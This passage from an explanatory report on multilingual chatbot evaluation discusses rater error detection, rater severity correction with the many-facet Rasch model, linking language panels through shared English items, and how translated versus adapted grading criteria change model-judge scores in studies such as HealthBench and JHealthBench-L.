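| An answer that clearly deserves the best or worst grade | The rater retreats to the middle |

Native speakers should take the test too, because an item that they also miss is probably testing more than reading.

The project can then calculate each rater's detection rate and false-alarm rate. As with measuring agreement, this takes more than a handful of items. If one rater catches nine of ten planted errors and another catches five, the difference could easily be luck, but if they catch 27 and 15 out of 30, their detection rates are clearly different (95% intervals of about 74% to 97% and 33% to 67%).

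Planted errors also show whether raters miss the same things. If two raters each miss 15 of the 30 errors and their mistakes are unrelated, they will have seven or eight misses in common on average. If they both miss the same 15, hiring another rater with the same background is unlikely to help.

Detection rates make a rough correction to the overall score possible:

$$\text{true share of faulty answers} = \frac{\text{share flagged} - \text{false-alarm rate}}{\text{detection rate} - \text{false-alarm rate}}$$

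For the poor readers in the model, this gives (0.185 − 0.05)/(0.50 − 0.05), or 0.30, which is the true share of faulty answers. The formula doesn't identify which faulty answers the raters missed, and it works only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. If the raters caught half of the planted errors but only 40% of the real ones, they would flag 15.5% of the answers, and the formula would give 23% instead of 30%.

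An easier check is to ask raters, after each answer, how well they understood it. Search researchers have asked assessors a similar question. *The relative effects of knowledge, interest and confidence in assessing relevance*, for example, compared assessors' reported confidence with their judgments. If a chatbot rater gives "no issues" to nearly every answer they found hard to follow, that suggests they choose this grade when they can't judge the answer, and someone else could reread those answers.

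A confidence grade only reveals difficulties that the rater notices. The Belgrade students could answer "I don't know" about any sentence. On the hardest sentence, 5 of the 91 students gave the right answer, 6 said they didn't know, and 80 chose a wrong answer.

A native reader can find errors that raters missed by rereading some of the answers the raters passed, without seeing the earlier grades. In the model, the poor readers who share their mistakes both pass about 78 answers, and 15 of those contain an error. A native reader who catches 90% of errors has about a 98% chance of finding at least one error by rereading 20 of those 78 answers. The good readers both pass about 63 answers, and on average fewer than one of those contains an error. Rereading passed answers can't reveal false alarms, so the native reader should also check some of the flagged answers.

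Raters can also check each other's work, as in *JuICE* (2026), a collection of cultural and linguistic errors in chatbot answers. Two native speakers from the same country and two language models separately marked errors in each answer. Each speaker then reviewed the errors marked by the other speaker and by the models. This gives raters a second chance to catch errors they overlooked, and it is easier to judge an error that someone has pointed out and explained than to find it unaided.

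The project kept an error only if every human reviewer agreed that it was one. This is a reasonable way to remove false alarms when the reviewers are native speakers, but with second-language raters it could also remove real errors that one of them didn't understand. Sending any split decision to a native reader would be safer.

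## Whether scores from different languages can be compared

Raters who understand the answers perfectly can still differ in how harshly they grade them. A project can detect this within one language by giving several raters the same answers, but it usually can't do so between languages, because Finnish raters grade only Finnish answers and Georgian raters only Georgian ones. If the Finnish answers get worse grades, the project can't tell from the averages whether the chatbot is worse in Finnish or the Finnish raters are harsher.

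High agreement within each panel doesn't show that scores from different languages can be compared. If every Finnish rater treated a wrong date as a serious error and every Georgian rater treated it as a minor one, both panels could reach a kappa of 1, and the chatbot would still look worse in Finnish for the same mistakes. Any study with separate national panels, including the one by the EBU and the BBC, has this problem. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*, which describes a joint test in ten languages, lists among its limitations the lack of standard grading rubrics and of ways to control subjective grading.

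### Separating harsh raters from bad answers

Differences in severity can be very consistent. In *Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026), pairs of model judges applied the same written criteria to 25,600 answers. The judges disagreed strongly on about a quarter of them, and GPT-4o-mini gave the higher grade in 99.6% of those cases. A project that can measure such a consistent difference can correct for it.

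The standard tool is the many-facet Rasch model, which Michael Linacre published in 1989 for tests graded by people. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) applies it to ratings of summaries. The model can be written as:

$$\ln\frac{\Pr(\text{grade } g+1)}{\Pr(\text{grade } g)}=Q_a-S_r-D_c-T_g$$

The left side is the log odds that rater $r$ gives answer $a$ the grade $g+1$ rather than $g$ on criterion $c$. On the right:

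- $Q_a$ is the quality of the answer.
- $S_r$ is the severity of the rater.
- $D_c$ is the difficulty of the criterion, which is higher if good grades are harder to get on it.
- $T_g$ is the threshold between the two grades.

Higher grades are better in this equation, so a project that uses 0 to mean nothing is wrong would first reverse its scale. Suppose the quality of an answer, minus the difficulty and the threshold, is 1. A rater of average severity ($S_r=0$) is then $e^1$, or about 2.7, times as likely to give the higher grade as the lower one. A rater with a severity of 1 is equally likely to give either.

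The model can't separate quality from severity if the panels have nothing in common. Adding the same amount $k$ to the quality of every Georgian answer and to the severity of every Georgian rater changes nothing, because

$$(Q_a+k)-(S_r+k)=Q_a-S_r$$

Good answers graded by harsh raters would therefore explain the grades exactly as well as poor answers graded by lenient raters. The software will still produce an estimate, but it will depend on built-in assumptions, such as both panels being equally severe on average.

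Shin, Li and colleagues warn of the same confusion when raters grade different subsets of a chatbot's answers, in *A Psychometric Framework for Context-Conditional Evaluation of LLM Tutoring in Programming Education*. They avoided it by having two experts grade all 249 exchanges, and found that the two differed little in severity. Panels in different languages can't all grade everything, but they can grade some of the same answers or share some bilingual raters who grade in both languages.

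### Linking two panels through English

Suppose a project grades incorrect content from 0 (nothing wrong) to 3 (mostly wrong), and both panels also grade the same set of English answers.

| | Own-language answers | Shared English answers |
|---|---|---|
| Finnish panel | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Georgian panel | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Gap | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The chatbot's answers averaged 1.2 in Finnish and 0.8 in Georgian, where a higher grade is worse. The two panels also graded the same English answers, and the Finnish panel's average was again 0.4 higher, at 1.1 against 0.7. The whole gap between the languages could therefore be due to the Finnish panel grading more severely. Shifting each panel's English average to the midpoint, 0.9, lowers the Finnish grades by 0.2 and raises the Georgian ones by 0.2, so both languages average 1.0.

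Translation researchers have used such shared sets for years. For *IndicTrans2* (2023), raters covering 16 Indian languages graded 50 pairs of English sentences. *SeamlessM4T* (2023) describes a set of 500 and says that even 50 to 100 items are useful for checking the quality of the ratings.

However, 50 answers is a small sample for measuring severity. If the difference between the two panels' grades for the same answer has a standard deviation of 0.8, the 95% interval for the average difference is about ±0.22, so the severity gap in the example could be from 0.2 to 0.6. With 500 answers, the interval would shrink to ±0.07.

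The SeamlessM4T raters scored the shared items in the middle of their ordinary work. Mixing the items in this way should also help to show whether raters become stricter or more lenient over time, which *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) points out can happen. However, English answers will stand out among Georgian ones, so raters may guess that the English answers are a test and score them more carefully.

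### Where the correction can go wrong

The correction assumes that each panel is as severe in English as in its own language, and that both panels read English equally well. If either assumption is wrong, the same four averages can mean something quite different:

| What is true | Severity gap on own-language answers | Real difference between the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Both assumptions hold | 0.4 | None |
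| The Georgian panel would have averaged 1.0 on the English set if it had read English as well as the Finnish panel | 0.1 | Finnish answers are worse by 0.3 |
| The Finnish panel is 0.2 harsher in Finnish than in English | 0.6 | Georgian answers are worse by 0.2 |

The second case is plausible because raters working in their second language can miss errors. The third could happen if Finnish raters forgive a small mistake about an English football club but not one about their own president.

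Licht, Gao and colleagues (2022) partly tested whether scores from different languages can be compared in *Consistent Human Evaluation of Machine Translation across Language Pairs*. Professional translators scored translations between English and their native language from 1 (worst) to 5 (best) for how well they kept the meaning. Every panel of translators also scored the same 1,000 pairs of English sentences. If a panel scored this set too high or too low, the researchers corrected its translation scores by the same amount. They acknowledge that comparing two English sentences is a different task from comparing an English sentence with a Georgian one, but simply assume that raters apply the same standards to both.

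The panels had also scored human translations in their own language pair. Those scores allowed a second correction, which assumed that the human translations were equally good in every language. The table gives some of the average scores for machine translation into English.

| | Uncorrected | Corrected with the English set | Corrected with human translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 4.94 | 4.64 | 4.64 |
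| Bulgarian | 3.70 | 4.19 | 4.19 |
| Bosnian | 4.75 | 4.73 | 4.49 |
| Urdu | 3.96 | 3.86 | 4.14 |

The two corrections match exactly for Hindi and Bulgarian, which suggests that the Hindi panel was lenient and the Bulgarian panel was harsh. For Urdu, the corrections go in opposite directions. The Urdu panel may have judged English pairs more leniently than its own language pair, or the Urdu human translations may have been worse than average, but the scores aren't enough to tell which.

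The English set seems to have helped overall. With it, the correlation between the panels' scores and BLEU, an automatic measure of translation quality, rose from 0.80 to 0.85 across both directions, compared with 0.83 with the human translations. This is only modest support because, as Licht and colleagues say, BLEU has serious faults. These results also don't cover chatbots' factual errors, where reading English poorly could matter more.

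Adding or subtracting a constant also fails near the ends of a scale. The Georgian panel gave translations into English an average of 1.04, and a correction that combined both methods lowered this to 0.90, below the lowest possible score of 1. The Rasch model avoids impossible scores because it shifts the odds of each grade instead of the grade itself.

The basic Rasch model gives each rater a single severity, which *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) calls potentially unrealistic. If the Finnish panel is harsh about wrong dates and lenient about misquotations, its measured severity will depend on how many errors of each kind the English set contains. The model will then fit the grades poorly. *Rating the Raters* (2026) recommends treating poor fit as information about the raters, the items or the quality being measured, so the project could look at dates and quotations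 separately.

A better way to link the panels would not rely on English. The project could plant the same errors in Finnish, Georgian and English versions of the same answers, and have each panel grade some answers in its own language and others in English. If the Georgian panel graded the Georgian versions 0.3 higher on average than the English ones, its English grades would be a poor guide to its Georgian grades. The project could then use the Finnish and Georgian versions to link the panels directly, provided that the errors were equally easy to spot in both languages.

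A model judge that reads both languages can grade more severely in one than in the other, so it may not be a reliable link between their scores. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) tested eight automatic evaluators on identical content in different languages and found that the scores from all eight differed systematically by language. Those that graded from 1 to 5 tended to give the highest scores in languages such as Hindi and Hebrew, and the lowest in several western European languages, including French and Spanish.

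### Two groups of raters in HelpSteer3

Raters can also differ in how readily they use strong grades. For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues used one contractor, Scale AI, for the general, scientific and coding tasks, and another, Translated, for tasks in 13 languages other than English. Agreement between raters, measured by quadratic weighted kappa, was 0.896 for the general part and 0.857 for the multilingual part. Both figures were calculated after the same kind of filtering as in HelpSteer2, and they measure agreement on preferences between two responses, scored from −3 to 3, not on grades for incorrect content.

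A rater who is equally harsh on both responses will still prefer the same one, so asking for preferences removes much of the effect of harshness. But Scale AI's raters most often called one response "better", while Translated's raters mostly gave ratings at or near a tie. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its raters, deliberately or not, to give stronger judgments. Alternatively, the multilingual prompts may have been easier, which would have left less difference between the responses. These prompts came from ShareGPT, a collection of users' conversations with ChatGPT from before April 2023.

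The coding prompts also came from ShareGPT, yet Scale AI's raters expressed strong preferences between the answers to them. This supports the explanation based on contractors, although differences between two pieces of code may be clearer, since one may run and the other may not.

The narrower spread of the multilingual ratings can account for their lower kappa. Quadratic kappa compares the average squared disagreement between raters with the amount expected by chance, which is roughly twice the variance of the ratings. The same disagreement therefore gives a lower kappa when the spread is narrower. The published standard deviations are 2.04 for the general part and 1.70 for the multilingual part. Together with the kappas, they imply an average squared disagreement of about 0.87 in the general part and 0.83 in the multilingual part, so the multilingual raters agreed with one another about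 as closely as the general raters did. Neither kappa shows whether "better" meant the same thing to both groups.

### The language of the grading guide

Even equally strict panels of raters can produce different scores if the scoring guide suits one language better. Most of the evidence comes from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of 5,000 health conversations. Physicians wrote English criteria for each conversation, and a model judge awards or deducts points for each criterion an answer meets.

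In exploratory checks, Liu and colleagues found that English answers to Spanish questions often scored higher than Spanish answers. Translating the criteria into Spanish raised the average grade of the Spanish answers. They don't report the size of the effect, but it led them to limit their main evaluation to English.

In *Filling the clinical gaps in the benchmark*, Hisada, Endo and colleagues (2025) translated all 5,000 HealthBench conversations into Japanese and graded GPT-4.1's Japanese answers against the English criteria. The overall score was 0.446, compared with 0.479 for English in the original HealthBench paper. Accuracy fell from 0.604 to 0.536, while instruction following fell much further, from 0.631 to 0.395. The researchers blame a mismatch between Japanese phrasing and the literal wording of the criteria. GPT-4.1 may also have written worse answers in Japanese, and this comparison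 can't separate the two effects.

Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026), in *JHealthBench-L*, ran a better test by grading the same answers twice, once with a plain Japanese translation of the criteria and once with a version that physicians had adapted to Japan. They used 79 conversations and answers from 18 models. In 44 of the conversations, the user's messages were identical in both versions, so only the criteria differed. The judge's verdict changed on 17.7% of the criteria whose text differed between versions and on 7.3% of those whose text was the same.

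In a conversation about acute chest pain, Claude Opus 5.5 correctly told the user to call 119, the Japanese emergency number. Its answer scored 0.51 under the translated criteria, which required Brazilian numbers, and 0.84 under the adapted criteria. None of the 54 answers to this question met the translated criterion about emergency calls, but 48 met the adapted one.

Changing only the wording of the criteria made almost no difference to the share met, so in this study their content mattered far more than their phrasing. However, both versions were in Japanese, and the language of the instructions may also have an effect. In *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026), a model judge graded English answers on several numerical scales, and its grades generally varied more between scales when the instructions were in Korean than when they were in English.

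These results all concern model judges. A Japanese doctor would probably notice that a Brazilian phone number was wrong for Japan, but might still mark an answer down for omitting it if the guide required it. Human raters may also rely less on literal wording than models do, though no comparable experiment seems to have tested this.

### Choosing between the remedies

| Remedy | Question it helps to answer | Main weakness |
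|---|---|---|
| Link the panels | Is the chatbot worse in Finnish than in Georgian? | Raters may grade the linking answers differently from ordinary ones |
| Adapt the level descriptions | Is the answer right for a reader in this country? | The standard may no longer be the same in every language |
| Compare models within a language | Which chatbot is better in Georgian? | It doesn't show how good either chatbot is compared with its performance in Finnish |

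Adapting a guide makes grades fairer to local answers but can make scores harder to compare. The Japanese physicians also fixed faults in the original criteria, including one that deducted eight points for telling a user what to do when an ambulance arrives. Hisada and colleagues therefore warn against comparing their scores with the English HealthBench results.

*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) proposes separating properties that don't depend on language, such as factual accuracy, from those that do, such as formality. This is a sensible start, but accuracy can depend on where the user lives, as it does for the advice to "call 119". More than 80% of the criteria that needed adapting specifically to Japan were about accuracy or completeness. It would be better to keep the definition of each grade the same everywhere, for example "could materially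 mislead the reader", and adapt the worked examples and the facts that raters check against. For unnecessary content, the guide should also list the polite phrases that readers of each language expect, so that raters don't mark them as padding.

These problems affect rankings of models less than they affect scores. Moving from the translated to the adapted Japanese criteria changed the order of only about 14 of the 153 pairs of models, and the top two stayed the same. A panel's severity also largely cancels out if the panel grades every model. Suppose lower scores are better, and the Finnish panel gives chatbot A 1.2 and chatbot B 0.9, while the Georgian panel gives them 0.8 and 0.5. B is ahead by 0.3 in both languages, even if the Finnish panel is harsher.

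The size of such a lead is less reliable than its direction. If a lenient panel gives nearly every answer a 0, the better chatbot can lead by only a little, so a smaller lead in Georgian might not mean that the two chatbots are closer in that language.

A project that only needs to choose a chatbot for each country can therefore rely on comparisons within a language. A project that needs to know whether the Georgian service is as good as the Finnish one has to link its panels, and should check how wrong its assumptions could be before the answer changes. In the worked example, if poor English reading shifted the Georgian panel's scores by 0.3 points, that would be enough to hide a real difference. The project would therefore need evidence of how well that panel reads English before reporting that the two services were equally accurate.
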